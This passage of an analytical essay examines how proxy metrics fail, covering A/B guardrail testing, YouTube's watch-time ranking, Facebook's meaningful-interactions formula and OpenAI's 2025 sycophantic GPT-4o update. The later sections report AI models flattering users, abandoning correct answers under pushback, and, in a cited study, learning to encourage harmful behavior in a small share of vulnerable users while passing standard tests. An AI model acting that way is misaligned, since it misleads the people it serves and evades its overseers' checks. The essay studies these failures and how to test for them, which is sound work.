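When a test can measure both the proxy and the north star, a company can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) calculated the best mix of clicks, the proxy, and plays, the north star, for a set of experiments at Netflix. At the median size of about 5 million users per group, clicks got 52% of the weight and plays 48%. At 25 million, plays got about 90%. In Chou's simulations, relying on an imperfect proxy alone produced more false positives as experiments grew, because a larger test can detect smaller effects on the proxy, including those of changes that do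 nothing for the north star.

### Guardrails with limits fixed before the test

A company can also limit the damage from an incomplete metric by adding guardrail metrics. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) recommends launching a change only if at least one success metric clearly improves, every guardrail metric stays within its limit, there is no significant evidence that any metric got worse, and there is no sign that the experiment itself was faulty. The paper gives the example of a change meant to increase music listening, with podcast listening as a guardrail in case people merely switch from podcasts to music.

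Suppose users listen to podcasts for an average of 60 minutes a week, and the team decides in advance that it can accept a loss of less than 0.6 minutes, or 1%. This limit is the non-inferiority margin. The test starts by assuming that the true effect, $\delta$, is a loss of at least 0.6 minutes, and the change passes only if the data make that implausible:

$$H_0: \delta \le -0.6 \qquad\qquad H_1: \delta > -0.6$$

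If each group has 500,000 users and listening time has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 100^2/500{,}000} = 0.2$. Suppose the group with the change listens to 0.2 minutes less. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{-0.2-(-0.6)}{0.2} = 2.0$$

This is above 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the change passes. With the same measured loss but only 200,000 users per group, the standard error is 0.32 and $z$ is 1.26, so the change fails. An ordinary test for harm would find no significant loss in either case. A team that used only that test could launch a harmful change because its experiment was too small to detect the harm.

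The team also has to set the margin before it sees the data. In the smaller test, losses of up to about 0.72 minutes remain plausible, so a team choosing afterwards could set the margin at 0.75 minutes and pass. Medical researchers who switch outcomes after a trial gain a similar advantage.

Extra guardrails make it harder for good changes to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. With ten guardrails, the chance is 11%. Spotify therefore designs its experiments to give each guardrail a higher chance of passing, which usually requires more users. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrail metrics get worse, but it doesn't report how many of those changes would have done lasting harm.

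Small losses can still add up. Twenty launches that each reduce podcast listening by 0.2 minutes per user per week would remove 4 of the 60 minutes, and most of them would pass a test with 500,000 users per group. To catch this, a company would need to limit the total loss over a year as well as the loss in each experiment.

Spotify has also predicted how one of its metrics could fail. *Beyond Winning* introduces a learning rate, the share of experiments that give a clear enough result to guide a decision, which was about 64%. Spotify warns that teams could raise this rate by planning tests to detect only large effects, because more tests that found nothing would then count as informative. It names three guardrails: the success rate, the number of completed experiments and the precision of the estimates. Together, the warning and guardrails are close to an entry on a failure list, but they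 lack a probability and a numerical limit.

### Changes that nobody has tried

Choosing a metric from past experiments works only if future changes resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that their method may work poorly where conditions change quickly. The assumption is reasonable when a company uses the metric to judge occasional ideas from its designers. It is much less safe when engineers train a ranking algorithm to maximize the metric, as social media companies do, because training may raise the metric in ways no designer would have proposed.

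For example, suppose a search company counts a click as successful if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds, and every past change that raised this metric helped users. An algorithm trained to raise the metric might favor rambling pages that take 30 seconds to reach the answer. If the company had never tested a change that promoted such pages, its past experiments would contain no evidence against the metric.

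The way analysts prepare the data can make this problem worse. Dmitriev and Wu describe removing experiments with implausible results, such as doubled revenue, from Bing's random sample because these results are almost certainly due to setup errors. This is sensible, but it may also remove rare cases in which a metric rose sharply for a bad reason. Averages can hide failures too. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, warns that a proxy can track the long-term outcome overall while pointing the wrong way for some groups of users.

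A team can fill some of these gaps by running small experiments on the failures it has listed. If it expects rambling pages to raise the metric without helping users, it can rank those pages higher for a small group and check whether the metric rises while users' ratings fall. The Bing bug was an accidental test of this kind. Deliberate tests can harm the people in them. After another Bing bug gave users a very bad experience, the affected groups had not fully recovered three months later. Deliberate tests also cover only the failures that someone has already thought of.

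## YouTube's watch time and Facebook's meaningful interactions

In 2012 YouTube began to rank recommended videos by how long people watched them instead of how often they clicked. In 2018 Facebook began to rank its News Feed, the stream of posts on a user's home page, by how much people were likely to comment, react and share. Both companies thought their old metric had misled them, and both wrote down some predictions about the new one before launch. Each company published its main prediction. More of Facebook's predictions became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress.

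### Why YouTube stopped counting clicks

In early 2011 YouTube's engineers were training its recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks, and views climbed. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) explains why the gain was misleading. A user who wanted footage of a fight would see a thumbnail of a punch, click it, and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try another video, and each attempt counted as a view. As with the extra queries at Bing, frustrated users could raise the metric more than satisfied ones.

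Suppose a viewer opens four misleading videos for 10 seconds each, then watches a real one for five minutes. The misleading videos account for four of the five views if YouTube counts clicks, but only 40 of the 340 seconds, or 12%, if it counts watch time.

Some uploaders exploited the old ranking. The "Reply Girls" copied the tags of popular videos so that their own videos would appear alongside them, and used thumbnails that showed cleavage. Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director in charge of recommendations, told WNYC Studios soon after the change that YouTube had been working on it since the previous year, and that such videos were not the only reason for it.

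### What YouTube expected, and what happened

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Goodrow proposes watch time as YouTube's goal | Email, described in a 2018 book |
| March 12, 2012 | YouTube tells creators that view counts will change | Notice from the time |
| March 15, 2012 | The new ranking starts | Later interviews |
| August 2012 | YouTube says some creators are changing the length of their videos | Post from the time |
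| October 2012 | YouTube extends watch time to search results | Post from the time |
| Late 2012 | YouTube sets a goal of one billion hours a day by the end of 2016 | 2018 book |
| 2015–2016 | YouTube adds viewer satisfaction to its recommendations | Later accounts, which differ on the year |
| January 2019 | YouTube limits recommendations of borderline videos | Post from the time |

Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Goodrow give the fullest account of the email in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. Goodrow recalls that switching to watch time was expected to reduce views, which creators cared about, and to cost YouTube money at first. Ads ran only before videos, so fewer views meant fewer ads. But the chapter quotes only a few words of the email, and Goodrow told the story after the change had succeeded.

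The prediction about views has better support. Three days before the new ranking launched, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) warned creators that videos people stopped watching would appear less prominently, "which will impact a video's viewcounts over time". It did not say by how much. According to Business Insider, total views fell by about 20% in one day.

MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012) reports a bigger drop, 28% since December, and calls it an expected effect of the change. But Softpedia reports that views had been falling since January, so the new ranking cannot explain the whole drop.

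Evidence on total viewing is less consistent. YouTube said in August 2012 that the time people spent watching had risen immediately. But Softpedia reported that total time on the site had fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. When YouTube extended watch time to search that October (The Next Web, 2012), it cited positive experimental results and predicted that total viewing time would increase. It published no figures from the experiments, which would have separated the effect of the ranking from the effects of other changes that year.

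Goodrow's colleagues also pointed out a way that watch time could fail. To argue for the metric, Goodrow asked them to imagine someone searching for how to tie a bow tie. One video explains it clearly in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may still not know how to tie one at the end. People at Google Search wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow preferred the long one. In the chapter, Goodrow argues that viewers are happier "by definition" when they watch seven minutes of a long video than all of a one-minute video. If that is true by definition, no evidence could show that watch time had risen while viewers were worse off.

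Within five months, some creators were making their videos longer to gain watch time, and others were making them shorter so more viewers would reach the end. YouTube told them neither tactic would reliably work, because the ranking credited a video for its contribution to the whole viewing session. But padding a video can keep people watching. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré describes a viewer who stays for a payoff that never arrives, and says no metric is a good indicator of value by itself.

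### Satisfaction surveys and borderline videos

YouTube reached a billion hours of watch time a day in October 2016. That year its engineers found about 150 small changes that raised watch time, some by as little as 0.2%. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have added about 35%. Small harms could have added up in the same way.

YouTube sometimes accepted a loss of watch time. When it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove, watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change. A team that judged changes by a three-week test of watch time would have rejected this one.

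According to Wojcicki, YouTube began adding satisfaction to its recommendations as early as 2015. But *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that the company dates the change to 2016, and that critics inside and outside the company had blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. In 2021, YouTube explained how it uses surveys to measure satisfaction. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos they give four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data.

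Surveys can detect padding but are much less useful for detecting falsehoods. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed Bergen and Shaw to a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes, because their viewers mostly agreed with them. YouTube has acknowledged that people may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. Chatbot developers who use ratings as a reward face a related problem.

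The company also received warnings about videos that came close to breaking its rules. The Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation, reports that before leaving in 2016, Google privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed keeping such videos on the site but removing them from recommendations. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal, and YouTube turned it down. In January 2019, YouTube (2019) announced that it would begin reducing recommendations of this "borderline content".

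YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reports that by that autumn, watch time of borderline videos from recommendations, excluding channels viewers subscribed to, had fallen by an average of 70% in the United States. The company used its own definition of borderline, and because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed. YouTube made more than 30 changes to recommendations in that period, and the size of the fall suggests that an earlier limit could have worked.

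YouTube disputes that it put engagement above everything else, and says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average. That may be true even if a minority of viewers find such videos very engaging.

### Facebook's aim and its formula

Facebook's *Hard Questions* (December 2017) said the company was trying to make its service "more about social interaction and less about spending time". The following month Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family, because research suggested that this was better for people than passively consuming videos and articles. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that he also predicted people would spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall.

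According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the platform. The new metric, which Facebook called meaningful social interactions or MSI, was supposed to reverse the decline. Facebook therefore had two goals for the metric, well-being and activity, but the metric counted only activity.

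According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a team chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights thus depended partly on what kept people posting, which may not be what they valued. Jenna Burrell of the research organization Data & Society noted that the document describing this work did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

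At launch, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction, such as the "love" or "angry" emoji, was worth 5, as was a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment of five different words could qualify. Metz puts replies to event invitations at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put them at 5 or 30, depending on the kind of reply.

The table scores two invented posts, treating every interaction as one between friends that counts in full.

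| Interaction | Points each | Photo of a new puppy | Attack on a politician |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likes | 1 | 300 likes = 300 | 40 likes = 40 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 "love" = 100 | 60 "angry" = 300 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | None | 20 reshares = 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 comments = 150 | 40 comments = 1,200 |
| **Total** | | **550** | **1,640** |

The puppy post gets about twice as many interactions, 325 against 160, but a third of the points. The formula could not distinguish 40 people arguing from 40 people congratulating a friend.

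Facebook reduced the score for interactions between people who were less close, multiplying points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If everyone who responded to the political post were a stranger to its author, its score would fall to 492, below the puppy post's. If half the points came from friends and half from strangers, its score would be 1,066, still well above the puppy post's.

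### The warning about angry reactions

In late 2017, as Facebook was finishing preparations for the change, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting reactions as five likes would give the News Feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* quotes the Washington Post's report on the leaked documents, in which a staff member also warned that favoring controversial posts could allow "more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently".

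The warning came before the launch on January 11, 2018, though the exact day is not public. It identified the part of the formula that might cause trouble and the kind of post that would benefit. However, it was phrased as a question and gave no probability or threshold, and nobody seems to have been responsible for checking the answer.

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed the concern about anger, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of the Post's reporting. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, toxic content and opposition to vaccines were more common among posts with many angry reactions. This finding does not measure how much of that content people saw because of the extra points. Reducing the weight gives better evidence, and the same article reports that doing so limited the spread of such content.

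Facebook still gave all reactions equal weight in December 2019. It later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it announced internally that it would cut this to zero around October 1. A planning document from July shows that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Setting the weight to zero had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If so, Facebook could have made this change three years earlier without losing engagement.

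But the angry reaction was only a small part of the problem. In the table, setting its weight to zero reduces the political post's score from 1,640 to 1,340, still more than twice the puppy post's, because most of the points come from comments. The Cato Institute also points out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight for reactions promoted far more affection than anger overall. This is a fair objection to saying the formula rewarded only anger, but it does not address the employee's concern, because an angry post could still gain an advantage over a merely popular one.

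### What Facebook found after the launch

The leaked documents record a series of findings and responses:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The ranking team finds that reliance on MSI is reducing daily use on Android phones in India |
| Summer 2018 | Surveys find that many users think their feeds have got worse |
| November 2018 | A researcher reports that posts with more negative comments get more clicks, first for BuzzFeed and then for other publishers |
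| April 2019 | Researchers report that European political parties are posting more negative content; a data scientist proposes limiting posts that spread through long chains of reshares |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook gives civic and health posts less credit for the comments and reshares they may attract further down the chain |
| April 2020 | A memo reports that Zuckerberg does not want to extend this change broadly |
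| August 2021 | Facebook says it is expanding tests that put less emphasis on comments and shares for political content |

Publishers and politicians noticed what the new ranking rewarded. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while self-care articles and news videos struggled. One BuzzFeed post about white people had received 16,000 comments. Under the launch weights, those comments could have counted as much as 480,000 likes if they were all long enough and given full weight.

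A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of Facebook's algorithm. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tactics, and BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in several countries, and their analysis of publishers' posts supported them.

The change did meet some of its aims. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. One internal memo said that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. A 2019 research note called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018. This is reasonable evidence that the change succeeded commercially, but it does not show that people were better off.

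Even Zuckerberg's prediction that people would spend less time on Facebook is hard to score. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but Metz, citing the 2019 note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be right if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, or if the two documents covered different periods.

Facebook denied that the change had caused society's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The company also told Metz that the new formula was not a "sea change", because earlier rankings had counted likes, comments and shares, and that it had tested three versions on some users before launch. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, said that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that the company had a team to find and reduce such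 problems. Facebook had therefore expected people to exploit the metric, and the disagreement is over how quickly it should have acted.

### Experiments on engagement ranking

The leaked findings cannot show how much of the anger came from ranking, because politics changed too. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this more directly on Twitter (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected tweets that the engagement algorithm had selected for each participant and tweets from the participant's chronological feed, then asked the participant the same questions about both.

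The algorithm showed people more angry tweets and more hostility toward political opponents. The political tweets it selected made readers feel worse about the other side, and readers did not prefer them to the political tweets in the chronological feed. In the same preregistered study, Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but risked showing people more of their own side's views, so a feed that optimized stated preferences would need its own failure list.

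Twitter and Facebook used different formulas, and showing people more hostile posts doesn't necessarily change their opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran experiments on Facebook with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), they removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, and their political polarization did not change significantly.

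A related experiment by the same group gave people a chronological feed. They spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but more political and untrustworthy content. Removing engagement ranking can therefore reduce one kind of bad content while increasing another. Again, people's political attitudes did not change detectably. For part of the study, the normal ranking included emergency changes by Meta, which complicates the comparison.

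More targeted changes can affect attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, and the experiment does not show whether it would grow over years of use.

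The evidence that YouTube's recommendations radicalize people is weaker. In some audits, bots or people who followed recommendations by a fixed rule received ideologically biased suggestions. But studies of real users' browsing found that, on average, they did not watch more radical content over time. In three experiments with more than 7,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, researchers detected no short-term polarizing effect from more extreme recommendations, although their method could have missed small effects. Most of these studies also took place after YouTube had begun limiting borderline videos, so they provide little evidence about its recommendations in 2016.

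### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction or failure | Record from before the launch | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: total views will fall | Public notice about view counts | Hit | YouTube accepted the loss |
| YouTube: long videos will beat short, useful ones | Only Goodrow's later account | Creators tried it; effect on viewers unknown | Satisfaction surveys |
| YouTube: recommendations will promote sensational or borderline videos | None published | Miss | Limits on tabloid videos, then on borderline ones |
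| Facebook: time spent will fall | Public announcement | Disputed | Facebook accepted the risk |
| Facebook: publishers will lose traffic | Company warning | Hit; BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% and Breitbart's 46% in half a year | Facebook accepted the loss |
| Facebook: extra points for reactions will favor controversial posts | Internal question | Hit for angry reactions | Weight cut to zero after almost three years |
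| Facebook: publishers and parties will provoke arguments to earn comments and reshares | None published | Miss, or a hit if "controversial content" counts as the class | Partial limits from 2020 |

In public, YouTube and Facebook mostly predicted losses on older measures, such as views and time. These losses were easy to foresee, and easy to announce because accepting them made the new metric look principled. Neither published a prediction that its new metric could rise while users became worse off. Employees made the best predictions of that kind in internal discussions.

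The scores probably overstate how well those employees predicted, because journalists who search leaked documents rarely report warnings that did not come true. The misses are also uncertain, since someone may have made a prediction that never leaked.

Both companies had fixes before they used them widely, and both judged fixes partly by the metric that had caused the problem. Goodrow recalls that once YouTube set its billion-hour goal, it "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". At Facebook, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented Zuckerberg with the proposal to limit credit for long reshare chains. According to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". If a post gained points by provoking arguments, removing those points was almost certain to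 lower MSI, so a more effective fix was more likely to fail this test. With a guardrail metric for harmful content, Facebook could have justified a fix even if MSI fell.

YouTube did act on one warning before launching a change. In 2017 it planned to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, instead of by the ads on each video. This could have made outrage more profitable. Two people familiar with the decision said Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan in October, partly because he worried it would worsen filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold. A third said the company dropped the plan because it made payments too complicated. Unlike Zunger or the Facebook employee who asked about reactions, Pichai had the authority to stop the launch.

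## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers had warned of this kind of failure since 2021, and OpenAI had its own rule that its models should not flatter people, but none of its launch checks measured flattery.

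Researchers call the behavior sycophancy. It includes praising weak work, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and finished about 24 hours later.

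OpenAI published two explanations. On April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how OpenAI had trained the model and added that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reward combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT remembers users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

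Neither account gives the weights of the signals or compares the model with one trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that later examined the update also concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

### How ratings can outweigh other signals

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they read it, but not whether the answer was true or whether the advice worked out a month later. Ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

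Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a cereal café. A simple reward for each answer would be

$$R = (1-w)Q + wL$$

where $Q$ is the score from the existing signals, $L$ is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and $w$ is the weight of the ratings. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Answer | $Q$ | $L$ | Reward at $w=0$ | Reward at $w=0.25$ | Reward at $w=0.5$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
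| Frank: explains the risks and suggests a cheap trial | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Flattering: calls the idea brilliant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Without ratings, the frank answer scores much higher than the flattering one. The two tie when $w$ is about 0.43, and the flattering answer scores higher when ratings make up half the reward. Facebook's designers made a similar choice of weights when they counted an emoji reaction as five likes.

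A team can also miss the problem by testing changes one at a time. Suppose, in the same example, that two changes each move a quarter of the total weight to signals that favor agreement. The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering one scores higher after both. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and each part of the April update had looked beneficial by itself.

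### Warnings before the update

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) credits Ajeya Cotra with raising concern about sycophancy in a 2021 blog post, and Ethan Perez and colleagues with demonstrating it in language models in 2022. The 2023 study found sycophancy in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more when users said they liked it. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers.

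To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which one people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers. Training a model to satisfy such preferences increased some forms of sycophancy, but choosing the best of several answers by the same standard reduced others. A reader of the study in 2023 could have predicted that ratings would sometimes reward flattery, but not how much a particular update would increase it.

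Later evidence suggests the link is even narrower. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

A closer warning came five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a problem as they might to a therapist, and some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users rated this way, the models learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating everyone else appropriately. Because another language model simulated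 the ratings, the experiment shows that models can learn to identify such users, but not how common they are.

OpenAI had also described the failure in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The version published on April 11, 2025 has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A good answer can be warm but mentions the pattern, while one that only praises the poem breaks the rule. This example could serve as a test question with little change. In February, OpenAI had already announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it was collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle in the document.

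### Why the update passed its checks

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed prompts, had experts try the model, checked its safety, and gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

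In the A/B test, users preferred the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the test was a poor check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked. If people enjoy flattery when they receive it, flattery raises the reward in training and then improves the A/B test results.

The human testers came closer to finding the problem. OpenAI reported that some of them felt the model was "slightly off" but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI had identified the specific failure as well as its general type.

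OpenAI launched the update because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Neither account reports how often testers had objected to models that turned out fine, so their objection may have looked less decisive then than it does now. If they disliked half of all candidates, managers could have learned little from one more objection. A record of past objections and outcomes would have shown how seriously to take this one.

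### What OpenAI changed

The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, including the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its improvements in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The cases do not show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or how much flattery contributed.

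In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations when it announced updates.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI graded responses for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. A model can improve on the score it trains on without improving elsewhere, so early measurements from real use are more informative. Sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

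The grade is now a training target, so it needs its own list of possible failures. A model might learn to add a token criticism to every answer, much as rewarding honesty has led models to add too many caveats. The card's section on sycophancy also doesn't specify a score that would have stopped the launch.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but did so only in February 2026. According to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Commercial pressure to please users also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

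OpenAI has kept adding tests. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. A May update to the default model improved on sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The August system card for ChatGPT's newest default models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy, but it reports tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations. Those tests cover some of the worst possible effects of flattery, but they might not detect undeserved praise for a business plan.

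In one of those tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI still released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI had better grounds for this decision than for the one in April 2025, because the experiments measured the harmful behavior itself. But a test is a launch criterion only if the team decides in advance which result would stop the release.

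### Flattery in current models

Sycophancy remains common across the industry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones as of September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's side than against it, and the imbalance had shown no significant trend since 2024. Google's Gemini models have not improved steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher is worse.

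Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. They asked 249 experts to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly expected its advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. The advice brought them closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A deliberately more flattering chatbot had no significant effect in either direction. The decisions were ordinary economic ones, so the result is weak evidence about people in a crisis.

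Participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so extra flattery does not always improve ratings. The people who tried HH may have liked something other than its flattery, such as its better memory.

### Whether OpenAI could have tested for it

Cotra's warning counts as a correct prediction of the type of failure, and it was public more than three years before the update. OpenAI had a written rule and some relevant prompts, but it had not set a limit for them.

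A developer could reply that it knows of hundreds of risks and cannot test for all of them before every update. Every extra test that can block a launch will also raise false alarms and stop some harmless updates, as happens with guardrail metrics.

This is a good reason not to let every test block a launch, but it does not excuse the missing sycophancy test. The update added user ratings to the reward, and flattery was already a well-documented risk of training on human approval. A team can choose which tests block a launch based on what it is changing. For example, OpenAI could have decided not to launch if the model flattered users in more than 20% of its answers to 500 prompts like the haiku question. A model that did so 30% of the time would almost certainly have failed. The limit should be a fixed number because the March version was already too flattering, so comparing the update with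 it would have hidden part of the problem.

Such a test would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious to users within days, but it could still miss harm aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models and often found no change. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as it had before training. They suggest looking for that kind of failure by carefully inspecting suspicious answers from the training conversations.

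## Catalogs of agents that exploited their rewards

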